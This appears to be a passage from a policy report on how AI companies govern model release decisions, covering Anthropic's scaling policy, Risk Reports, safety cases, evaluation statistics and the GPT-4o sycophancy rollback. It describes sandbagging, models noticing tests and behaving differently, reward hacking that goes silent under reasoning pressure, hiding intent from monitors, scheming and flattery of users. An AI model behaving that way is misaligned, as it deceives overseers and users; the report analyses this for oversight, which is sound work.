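Anthropic also used Opus 4 in an experiment that led to the present system. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that the model would cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. The company's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. Anthropic finished it in October 2025, five months after the model's release. The release did not depend on the report, because Anthropic had determined that the model was below the research-automation threshold that would have required such an assessment.

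That threshold was becoming hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, the company replaced the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the earlier promise to hold back any model whose risks Anthropic could not reduce to an acceptable level, on the grounds that one developer's restraint achieves little if its competitors carry on. It introduces the Risk Report, a recurring assessment of the dangers from Anthropic's models and of the company's reasons for proceeding. Anthropic has since amended the policy four times, and on 2 December 2026 it still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

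Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly available models. It also covers a model that only staff use if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, because it might either act against the company's intentions or automate research. Any internal model that does large-scale research entirely by itself is included automatically.

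The internal experts who assess the risks also draft the report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report and the comments, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about "any downstream deployment or development plans". This corrects one weakness of version 2.2, because the two executives now see the criticism before they approve the report.

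The executives also have to address whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the remaining risks. A Risk Report must state whether they do and, if so, explain why, giving reasons that others could dispute. The old policy, version 2.2, did not require this judgment for each model, and a model with the right safeguards could go ahead.

However, Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. It published the first in February 2026 and the next in August. Between the two, it decided to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April and to launch Claude Fable 5 in June. Only the RSO's duties specifically include approving decisions like these, under the wording "relevant model development or deployment decisions". The board and the LTBT are notified promptly after the two executives approve a Risk Report, whereas version 2.2 required notice before a release.

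Off-cycle updates, which are published analyses of a single model, partly fill this gap. Anthropic refined the rules for them in version 3.3 of its policy, in May 2026. The company must publish an update when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only by staff, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the risks of misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic makes these determinations itself, and the policy has no approval procedure for updates like the one for full reports.

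Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August 2026, with information up to 15 July. The 30-day gap is the longest the policy allows. The report's case on misalignment has eight main claims, most of them worded as a likelihood or a level of risk. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about is "very unlikely". The report also has a section on the review that models go through before staff use them, and it includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, the model family being assessed.

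In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release, so outsiders would probably not have heard of it through a system card. It also disclosed the unprotected contractor platforms and, as Constantin noted, downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. Each Risk Report must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one, which gives Anthropic an occasion to correct itself in public that has no equivalent at a company that assesses a model only once, at release.

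Anthropic still writes the reports, judges its own progress and chooses what to remove. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, called this "grading its own homework", although they thought the reports made the company more transparent. Their concern has some support from the evaluator METR, which concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this part of the February report did not adequately justify its conclusion.

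Version 3.4 also changed who inside Anthropic can check the work. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to receive the complete Risk Report. Now at least 200 employees receive it, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. Access is still broad compared with OpenAI, where staff can request a summary of the testing results and SAG's recommendations. But researchers who get the redacted version may now lack information they would need to spot a mistake in the report's arguments.

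### When the board and the Trust must approve

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have the exclusive power to decide, except when an argument from marginal risk "plays a major role in a decision to move forward". In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk its competitors already create. Such an argument can justify releasing a model that is dangerous in absolute terms, on the grounds that similar models are available anyway.

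It makes sense to require more signatures when a company relies on this argument. Nearly every developer can point to a rival, so the argument is easy to believe, and if all developers rely on it, none has a reason to stop. The directors and trustees are at least one step further from the competition than the people running the company.

If Anthropic thinks that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and its case rests even partly on marginal risk, the Risk Report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic needs approval from its board and the Trust only if marginal risk plays a major role in its case.

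The policy makes the RSO responsible for interpreting it, including deciding which of these applies, so the RSO can influence whether their own decision needs further approval. If the executives conclude in the report that the absolute risk is low, they can approve the report themselves. If they conclude that the risk is high but that rivals are no safer, they probably need approval from the board and the Trust. This gives them a reason to prefer the first conclusion when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic tries to counter this by promising to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small.

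Williams and Freund suggested a simpler trigger, requiring the board to sign off before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability. Determining that level would also take judgement, but the requirement would apply before release and would not depend on which argument the executives had chosen.

The LTBT has gained other powers during 2026. Since version 3.2 of its policy, in April, Anthropic must regularly brief the trustees on training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses. The trustees can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. The briefings matter most for launches between Risk Reports, because the trustees might otherwise hear nothing official until after the launch. But the policy does not give the Trust a way to stop a particular launch.

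It also does not provide for the trustees to state publicly whether they agree with a Risk Report. They do comment publicly on broader matters, as Anthropic gave them the closing commentary in its annual Public Benefit Report, which assesses the company against its charter (Anthropic, 2026).

The board has a firmer role in changing the policy. The chief executive and the RSO propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. This power can affect release decisions. On 26 May 2026, two weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, version 3.3 replaced the old definition of CB-2, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, with the one based on scarce experts. Anthropic then judged Mythos 5 against the new definition.

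The change was defensible because the old definition, read literally, covered models that Anthropic had never meant to include. But the people who were about to apply the threshold proposed its new wording shortly before a launch. The board's approval was the main internal check on this conflict of interest. Anthropic's public log of changes describes the amendment but not what the directors asked.

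### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Other large developers describe their decisions in less detail. The fullest comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI. They examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that most left it unclear who made the final decision or who could veto it. The four companies below were working under frameworks published in 2025 or earlier.

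Google DeepMind had the least developed governance of the four. The researchers found no executive responsible for risk, no management risk committee, and almost nothing on how staff should escalate a problem. The company has an internal process for judging whether safeguards work, and it uses safety cases, but it often makes steps optional. For example, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and outside advice on safeguards is at the company's discretion. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (the company's term for a capability threshold) and poses a material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to inform the appropriate government authorities. It does not commit to publishing its evaluation results.

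Microsoft was the only one of the twelve companies to designate risk owners explicitly, by delegating authority over risk to named categories of senior executive. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised the company for not clearly defining that officer's duties. Microsoft had the best provision for internal audit, in which a unit independent of the managers concerned checks whether controls work. It commits to retesting models at least every six months and to publishing information about their capabilities and limitations. It has no committee like OpenAI's SAG between its testers and executives.

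At Meta, a leadership team makes the decision after leaders from several disciplines help assess the risk. The company works from threat scenarios, which are concrete accounts of how a disaster might happen, such as an AI system breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" such a scenario. A model that adds nothing to what attackers can already do elsewhere does not meet that test. Marginal risk is therefore part of Meta's threshold, whereas Anthropic refers a decision to its board and the Trust if it relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument.

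xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives the vaguest account of how it decides whether to go ahead with a model. It has more to offer on emergencies, but it keeps discretion at every step. It "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, for instance, if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". An early draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. xAI also released that model without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results.

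The table compares these arrangements with OpenAI's and with both versions of Anthropic's policy. The entries for the last four companies are based on the SaferAI assessment.

| Developer | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can overrule | What is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, version 2) | Safety Advisory Group, appointed by leadership | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Board of directors | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, the group's decision and reasoning; public reasons for major launches |
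| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Internal teams and outside experts, sometimes after the decision | Chief executive and RSO | No specific power; board and LTBT informed before release | Capability and Safeguards Reports with feedback; public summaries |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Internal staff and usually trusted outsiders | Chief executive and RSO | Board and LTBT, by withholding approval when marginal risk plays a major role | Risk Reports and off-cycle updates, public with redactions |
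| Google DeepMind | Internal process for assessing safeguards; outside advice optional | No risk executive or management risk committee | No clear veto | Safety cases; no commitment to publish evaluation results |
| Microsoft | Some internal audit; no management risk committee | Designated senior executives | No clear veto | Public information on capabilities and limitations |
| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | No clear veto | Threat scenarios published in the framework |
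| xAI | No management risk committee | Vague | No clear veto | Commitment to share evaluation results, not kept for Grok 4 |

A company's board can normally overrule its managers, even if the company's safety framework doesn't say so. The fourth column covers only powers specific to release decisions. These matter because directors with a defined role in a release are more likely to receive the evidence in time and to be expected to have an opinion on it.

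Two smaller developers arrange the decision differently. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, its head of responsible AI, its head of technology risk and its general counsel. None of the four has building or selling models as their main job. At Cohere, a Canadian company, the chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, so the decision falls to someone who understands the tests but may also have a large stake in the model.

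### What the framework scores measure

To measure these differences, the SaferAI researchers drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on every criterion, from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for exemplary treatment. The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Within each area, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought mattered more for effective risk management.

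The governance quarter covers how the company makes decisions, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, internal and external audit, board oversight, the company's attitude to risk, and transparency. Anthropic scored highest with 49 percent, followed by G42 with 38, OpenAI with 35 and Microsoft with 25. xAI scored 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12. The median of all twelve companies was 20.

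A company that copied the best existing provision on every governance criterion would have scored 75 percent, the highest such figure for any of the four areas and the furthest above the median. The equivalent figure for risk analysis was only 39 percent. The researchers' explanation is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods of analysing the risks of advanced AI are still being developed. If so, companies have less excuse for weak governance than for imperfect tests, because they can appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit without a scientific advance.

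Different companies have the best provisions in different areas. OpenAI scored 90 percent for its advisory committee, while Anthropic scored 10 percent because it collects comments on particular decisions but has no permanent group. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having a dedicated risk executive, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

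The researchers had a reservation even about the 75 percent for the RSO. Many industries separate the people who take risks in running the business from those who advise and challenge them, and have auditors check both groups. The researchers could not tell which of the first two groups the RSO belonged to, because the officer both approves training and deployment decisions and oversees compliance with the policy. Version 3.4 of the policy keeps this combination. It puts the RSO in an awkward position if someone reports that a release the RSO approved broke the policy. Anthropic now lets staff take such a report to at least one other executive.

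*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges limits to its method. It measures what companies have written, and they may do more than they promise or, like xAI with Grok 4, less. It also measures whether a provision exists more than whether it is any good. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scores 90 percent on a criterion that gives credit for its defined duties and place in the procedure. But leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without its participation, so the score is weak evidence that the group could change a chief executive's mind.

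The scoring also involves judgement, since reasonable people could differ over whether a vague paragraph deserves 25 or 50 percent. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores so that others could check them. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came second on governance. The rankings also depend on the method. Meta scored 21 percent overall and Google DeepMind 20, because Meta made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5.

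Anthropic's scores are also limited because they are for version 2.2, and the company has since removed some of the provisions that earned them. For example, it got 100 percent for scheduling model evaluations by both the calendar and the growth in computing power, but version 3.4 sets only a calendar for its Risk Reports. Other provisions are new, including the LTBT's power to withhold approval when a decision relies heavily on marginal risk.

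## What must a report say for a decision-maker to judge it?

The executives who approve a release work mainly from written reports, such as OpenAI's Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report. To judge a test score, they need to know which version of the model the testers used, how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities, how uncertain the result is and what nobody tested. They also need to know what new finding would change the report's conclusion, so they can tell how fragile it is.

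### Which model, and how hard the testers tried

A model keeps changing during post-training, so the version that testers examined in March may behave differently from the one released in May. Customers can change it again by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). A Fortune article about the safety information Google had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a warning that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the original model.

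Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Mythos 5 runs without some of Fable 5's safeguards, so a test of how often Fable 5 blocks dangerous requests would be a poor guide to Mythos 5. Testers should therefore record the exact version, the active safeguards and the tools the model had, and explain why their results should hold for the product the company plans to launch.

*Elicitation* is the work of bringing out a model's abilities. A model with one attempt and no tools may fail at a hacking task that it would complete with ten attempts and a command line. A report is more useful to a decision-maker if it states how many attempts the testers allowed, how long they spent improving the prompts and software, and whether scores were still rising when they stopped. A score that rose from 40 to 48 to 55 percent over three weeks might have kept rising if the testers had had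 more time.

A measured ability is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a task under fair conditions can do it, but a failure may be due to a poor prompt or a refusal rather than a lack of ability. The blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that even the most skilled team cannot draw out everything that internet users will after release, so a company should allow for this when it sets its thresholds.

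Scores can also be too high. A model may have seen the answers during training, or found a way to fool the marking software, so testers should explain how they checked for both problems.

A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets staff either find a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging or use a conservative upper bound on how the model would score without it. To set that bound, someone has to choose how much to add to the measured score, and the decision-maker should see that number and the reasons for it.

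Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) is unusually open about weak elicitation. One of its main claims is that Claude Opus 4 was poor at deception on complex tasks. Among the test results supporting this claim, Anthropic included a section headed "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities," so even a director who read only the table of contents would have seen the caveat.

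Gaps in testing are harder to report because some of them are unknown. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gave the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Developers often monitor models by reading this reasoning, so the ability could help a model hide what it is doing. Nobody knew about it at release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. A company can address such gaps only by retesting older models when new tests appear. But it can list the gaps it knows about, such as the long stretches of independent work that Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview tested too lightly.

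### A score just below the threshold

Suppose a developer sets an indicative threshold of 60 percent on a 100-question test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the model answers 55 questions correctly. A summary might read "the model scored below the threshold", which is true but leaves out how close the result is.

The 100 questions are a sample of all the questions the testers could have asked. With a different sample, the score would probably have been a little higher or lower. The standard error measures this variation. For a proportion, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For a score of 55 percent on 100 questions, it is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from about 45 to 65 percent. If the testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions,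 about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

The threshold of 60 percent is well inside the interval, so the test does not rule out that the model has reached it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 60 percent would score 55 or lower about 18 percent of the time. To rule out 60 percent with the same score, the testers would need about 380 questions.

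How much this matters depends on what the company must show. A score of 55 percent would allow OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to clear the model. Until February 2026, Anthropic required an argument that a model was still far from the threshold, which the same score would have supported only weakly.

The interval also assumes that the questions are representative of the skill that matters, that the marking is correct, and that the answers are independent of one another. The last assumption often fails. If the 100 questions came in 20 groups of five, each about a single experiment, and the model got either all five right or all five wrong in each group, the testers would effectively have only 20 results, and the interval would widen to about 33 to 77 percent.

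The interval also doesn't account for poor elicitation. If another month of work on the prompts would have added ten points, the model's real ability is closer to 65 percent, and asking thousands more questions with the old prompts would narrow the interval without correcting the score. A useful report would give the score, the interval and the testers' estimate of how much higher the score could have been with better elicitation. It could also commit the company in advance, for example to treating the model as having crossed the threshold if better prompts would raise its score by five points.

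### No harmful acts in 300 trials

A different problem arises when testers look for bad behaviour and find none, because this does not prove that the model is safe. For example, testers might give a model 300 tasks in which it could do something harmful, such as deleting a colleague's files to save time, and find that it never does.

If the model did this in 1 percent of tasks, it would have a 0.99 chance of getting through one task without doing it. Its chance of getting through all 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.05. The testers would then have about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing nothing, so they cannot rule out a 1 percent rate at the usual 95 percent level of confidence.

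Statisticians use a shortcut for this called the *rule of three*. After n trials with no harmful acts, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. The three comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Here the limit is 3/300, or 1 percent.

At a rate of 1 percent, a model would commit 10,000 harmful acts in a million tasks, and a popular model can carry out that many tasks very quickly. The 10,000 is an upper limit based on the evidence, and the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to one act in a million tasks, the testers would need about three million trials with no harmful acts.

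A larger test lowers the limit. If a particular harmful act never occurred in 54,000 tasks, about as many as OpenAI replayed for GPT-6 Astra, the upper limit on its rate would be about 56 in a million. At that rate, a million tasks would include about 56 such acts, which would be a nuisance if the act were deleting a file but an emergency if it were trying to steal the model's weights. A decision-maker therefore needs to know the number of trials, the expected amount of use and the severity of the act.

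The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the testers notice every harmful act. If the software checking the transcripts catches only half of the harmful acts, the limit doubles to 2 percent.

The weakest assumption is that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real work. OpenAI has published extracts from its models' reasoning that cast doubt on this. In one, a model was told not to use code for a calculation. It considered whether anyone could tell if it did, concluded that someone inspecting the conversation would see the code, and decided to obey. In another, a model working on a coding task that was impossible to complete properly considered whether hidden tests would check its work after it submitted an answer.

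If a model recognises a test and behaves well because of it, that trial is not evidence about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. Suppose a model did no harm in 300 trials but recognised 270 of them as tests. Only 30 trials would be informative, and the upper limit on its rate of harm in real use would rise from 1 percent to about 10 percent. If it recognised all 300, the trials would set no limit. Testers may not know how many trials the model recognised, because its output does not always show when it suspects a test.

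Developers have started to address this in their reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a model the company launched in October. Its assessment of help with weapons has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, and its assessment of loss of control has one on key assumptions. OpenAI and Anthropic also replay real work, which makes tests harder for models to recognise. A decision-maker should still ask how often the model appeared to notice that it was being tested, and how the conclusion would change if the true figure were higher.

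### When one figure misleads

An accurate number can mislead if the report leaves out other numbers needed to interpret it. The same Google report has a good example involving reward hacking, which is when a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. For instance, a model might rewrite a test so that its faulty code passes.

Google researchers analysed an existing small training run to learn what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning as well as on its answers. The run was "not part of any production model", according to the passage quoted by Cheng. During the run, the frequency of words related to hacking in the reasoning fell by 61 percent.

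An executive who saw only that figure would probably conclude that the training had made the model more honest. But features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If the 26 percent increase applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46. Silent shortcuts therefore roughly quadrupled while the most reassuring figure improved.

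The researchers also had a comparable run from after they stopped making the reasoning visible in training. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall.

This was one small run, and the signs of hacking in the solutions are only a proxy, so the percentages may not carry over to a large model. But any developer whose safeguard relies on reading a model's reasoning needs to measure how often the model misbehaves without writing about it. A fall in open discussion of misbehaviour might mean that the model is behaving better or that its reasoning reveals less to the monitor, and the decision-maker cannot tell which from the 61 percent alone.

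### How a safety case connects the evidence

A report can include all these details and still leave the reader unsure what conclusion they support together. A safety case is meant to solve this by using the evidence to argue that the model is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds to the usual definition that this argument must be defensible, and ties it to a particular context of use. The context matters because an argument that a model is safe for staff to use under close monitoring may not hold when millions of customers use it.

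Safety cases came to AI from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers set up processes for producing and reviewing them. It also proposed that governments encourage safety cases and consider using them to assess compliance with future regulation.

A safety case has a claim, an argument for it, evidence and rebuttals. Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new model for programming but worries that the model might sabotage its security software. The claim is that the risk of serious sabotage during staff use is acceptably low. The argument is that the model would have to attempt sabotage and get past a monitor, and both are unlikely. As evidence that an attempt is unlikely, the company has 300 trials without one. To test the monitor, testers told the model to hide some sabotage and counted how often the monitor caught it.

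The rebuttals are the reasons this might be wrong. The model may have recognised the 300 trials as tests. The monitor may depend on the model's reasoning, and the model may have learned to leave its shortcuts out of that reasoning, as in Google's experiment. The company can answer a rebuttal with more evidence, weaken the claim, or leave the rebuttal open and visible to the decision-maker. All of these problems could go unnoticed in an ordinary list of test results, because nobody has to explain what each result is supposed to prove.

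Safety engineers call such rebuttals *defeaters*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of them for an example company, RobotCorp, whose employees work with AI agents. Some concern the company's controls, others the claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and others the structure of the argument. Several remain open. The company needs more evidence or a better argument to answer those, but the case may still succeed.

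One open defeater challenges RobotCorp's assumption that it has identified all residual risks, because continued use of agents may change employees' behavior in unforeseeable ways. It is marked as high in the table and listed as something that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve. Whoever approves the deployment has to decide whether to accept it, and can do so more responsibly if it is written down.

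Another entry in the table shows that two claims rest on the same proxy test. This is easy to miss, because two claims look like more support than one. Suppose an argument holds if either of two claims is true, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent, but if a flaw in a shared test would undermine both, that chance could be as high as 10 percent.

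RobotCorp's case builds on an earlier one by Google DeepMind, which argued that a model could not scheme, meaning secretly pursue its own goals, because it lacked abilities such as stealth. RobotCorp's case also relies on controls that would limit the damage if the model did have those abilities. Many objections that would defeat an argument based only on inability are therefore less serious for RobotCorp's case. This gives decision-makers a practical reason to ask whether a case depends on inability alone, especially as models become more capable and inability becomes harder to argue.

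### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has extended the idea from release to training. In guidelines from September 2026, it called for safety documentation during training and described what the documentation should cover and who should challenge it. The fullest account is *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary by 卜 for the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn.

The documentation should cover three layers of protection: training, containment and monitoring. In training, staff should check the training data and the software that grades the model, and use AI agents to find and repair exercises that reward cheating. They should also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response, which undermines the rule of three. Containment includes tamper-proof records of what the model did and repeated attempts to break out of the sealed environment. Monitoring should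 miss as few known kinds of misbehaviour as possible.

OpenAI also sets out in advance what would interrupt a run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. If staff discover a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they should immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run. This is a good way to state what would change a conclusion, because the people running the training do not have to decide under pressure whether a new finding is serious enough to justify a pause.

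Before a run starts or continues, someone who did not write the safety case should look for flaws in its argument, independently assess the risk, and write a dissent report. The training team has to respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

This gives the reviewers more power than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise on a launch. A training team has to convince every reviewer, so the support of one sympathetic executive is not enough. But the reviewers may seldom want to use the veto, because all those named hold senior posts at OpenAI, and those who lead research have an obvious interest in training better models.

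OpenAI also wants the senior leader in charge of a run to be directly responsible for its safety case, and to count safety in performance reviews. This could make leaders take the case more seriously, but it could also make them reluctant to admit its flaws, which is a reason to have someone else write the dissent. OpenAI presented the guidelines as recommendations that it was still putting into practice and expected to revise.

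### Who argues against the case

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want them to succeed. They choose the claim, select the evidence and decide which rebuttals to answer. This creates a risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. A formal structure may make this worse, because numbered claims can make a one-sided argument look more rigorous than it is.

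An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming gives some support to this worry. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) called the case an excellent example for trying out a review process, but found important gaps and shortcomings, given how much depends on a deployment decision. The reviewers attributed them to the state of the field and did not blame Google DeepMind in particular. The gaps show that a serious developer can publish a safety case that is not yet good enough for the decision it is meant to support, though they are not proof of bias.

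One remedy is to assign a reviewer to argue against the case. Nobody then has to volunteer to object, and the reviewer succeeds by finding problems. The review can become a formality if the reviewer has only two days and a polished summary, because they will mostly find flaws in the summary. The reviewer needs enough time, access to the raw transcripts, and a manager who does not also run the training.

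It also helps to put the dissent in writing and send it to the decision-maker with the case. This preserves the original wording of an objection, which meeting minutes can omit or reduce to "some concerns were discussed". If the team must reply, the decision-maker can see whether it answered the objection or only acknowledged it. OpenAI's guidelines combine these measures with an assigned critic. They still depend on staff who feel able to disagree, and Korbak and colleagues, one of whom had co-led OpenAI's safety-case programme, warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

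Outside experts are less exposed to this pressure, and they may know of problems nobody inside the company has considered. Under OpenAI's guidelines, auditors should have enough access to check whether a safety case's contents are valid, and the board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to see the case. Reviewers need this access because if they receive only the finished argument, they can check its logic but have to trust its evidence.

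One weakness of outside review is that a company that dislikes the criticism can stop sharing its safety cases. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case raised this risk and said they had taken care to keep their critique constructive. A decision-maker who wants frank advice would do better to commission the review before the decision and agree in advance that the reviewers can publish their findings.

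## What happens when test results get in the way of a launch?

Decision-makers can see evidence against releasing a model and still release it, as two launches at OpenAI show. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, even though some of its expert testers had doubts. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and told critics that a safeguard in its own framework did not apply.

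### The GPT-4o update

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a training reward based on whether users gave the model's answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concluded that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or their real interests.

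Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and measured how they reacted. But some staff who had spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's published rules for how models should behave discouraged it.

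Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal results. The people deciding on the launch would then have heard that the model felt off, but not the specialists' much more precise complaint.

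OpenAI described the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". This put the burden of proof on the people who objected. The company could instead have asked whether anyone had shown that the new personality was harmless. Nobody had, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI mentioned no deadline in its account, so a short delay would probably have done little harm. In that time, staff could have given the old and new versions the same hundred bad business plans and counted how often each version praised them.

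The good A/B test results were also weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-ups, and the A/B test measured thumbs-ups too, along with users' preferences and how they used the product. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the test because users would like its answers, whether or not those answers were good for them.

The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the "vibe checks", the expert testers' impressions of the model (Willison, 2025). He was right about this launch, but expert impressions can be wrong, and OpenAI gave no figure for how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out fine. A vague doubt is a good reason to run another test, even if it may not be enough to cancel a launch.

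OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and users soon complained about the model's flattery. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people were exposed even in those few days.

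The restored version was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, but the company did not want to lose the gains in maths, science and coding from the March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The problem lasted through the spring and summer, and the April update was available too briefly to explain most of it.

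After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (making things up), deception, reliability and personality as concerns that could block a launch. Previously, its blocking tests had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and it had used tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. OpenAI also committed to stopping a launch on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when the A/B tests looked good. It promised sycophancy tests, explicit approval of each model's behaviour before launch, and early trials with volunteers for some updates.

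OpenAI did not say whose objection would block a launch. These concerns mostly fall outside the Preparedness Framework, so the Safety Advisory Group has no defined role in handling them. Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that a newer and safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

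### From months of testing to days

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers had six months to work on GPT-4, but only days for the newer o3 model (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). Eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models externally described the shorter deadlines (TechBriefly, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns*, 2025). Sources said the company wanted to keep up with competitors.

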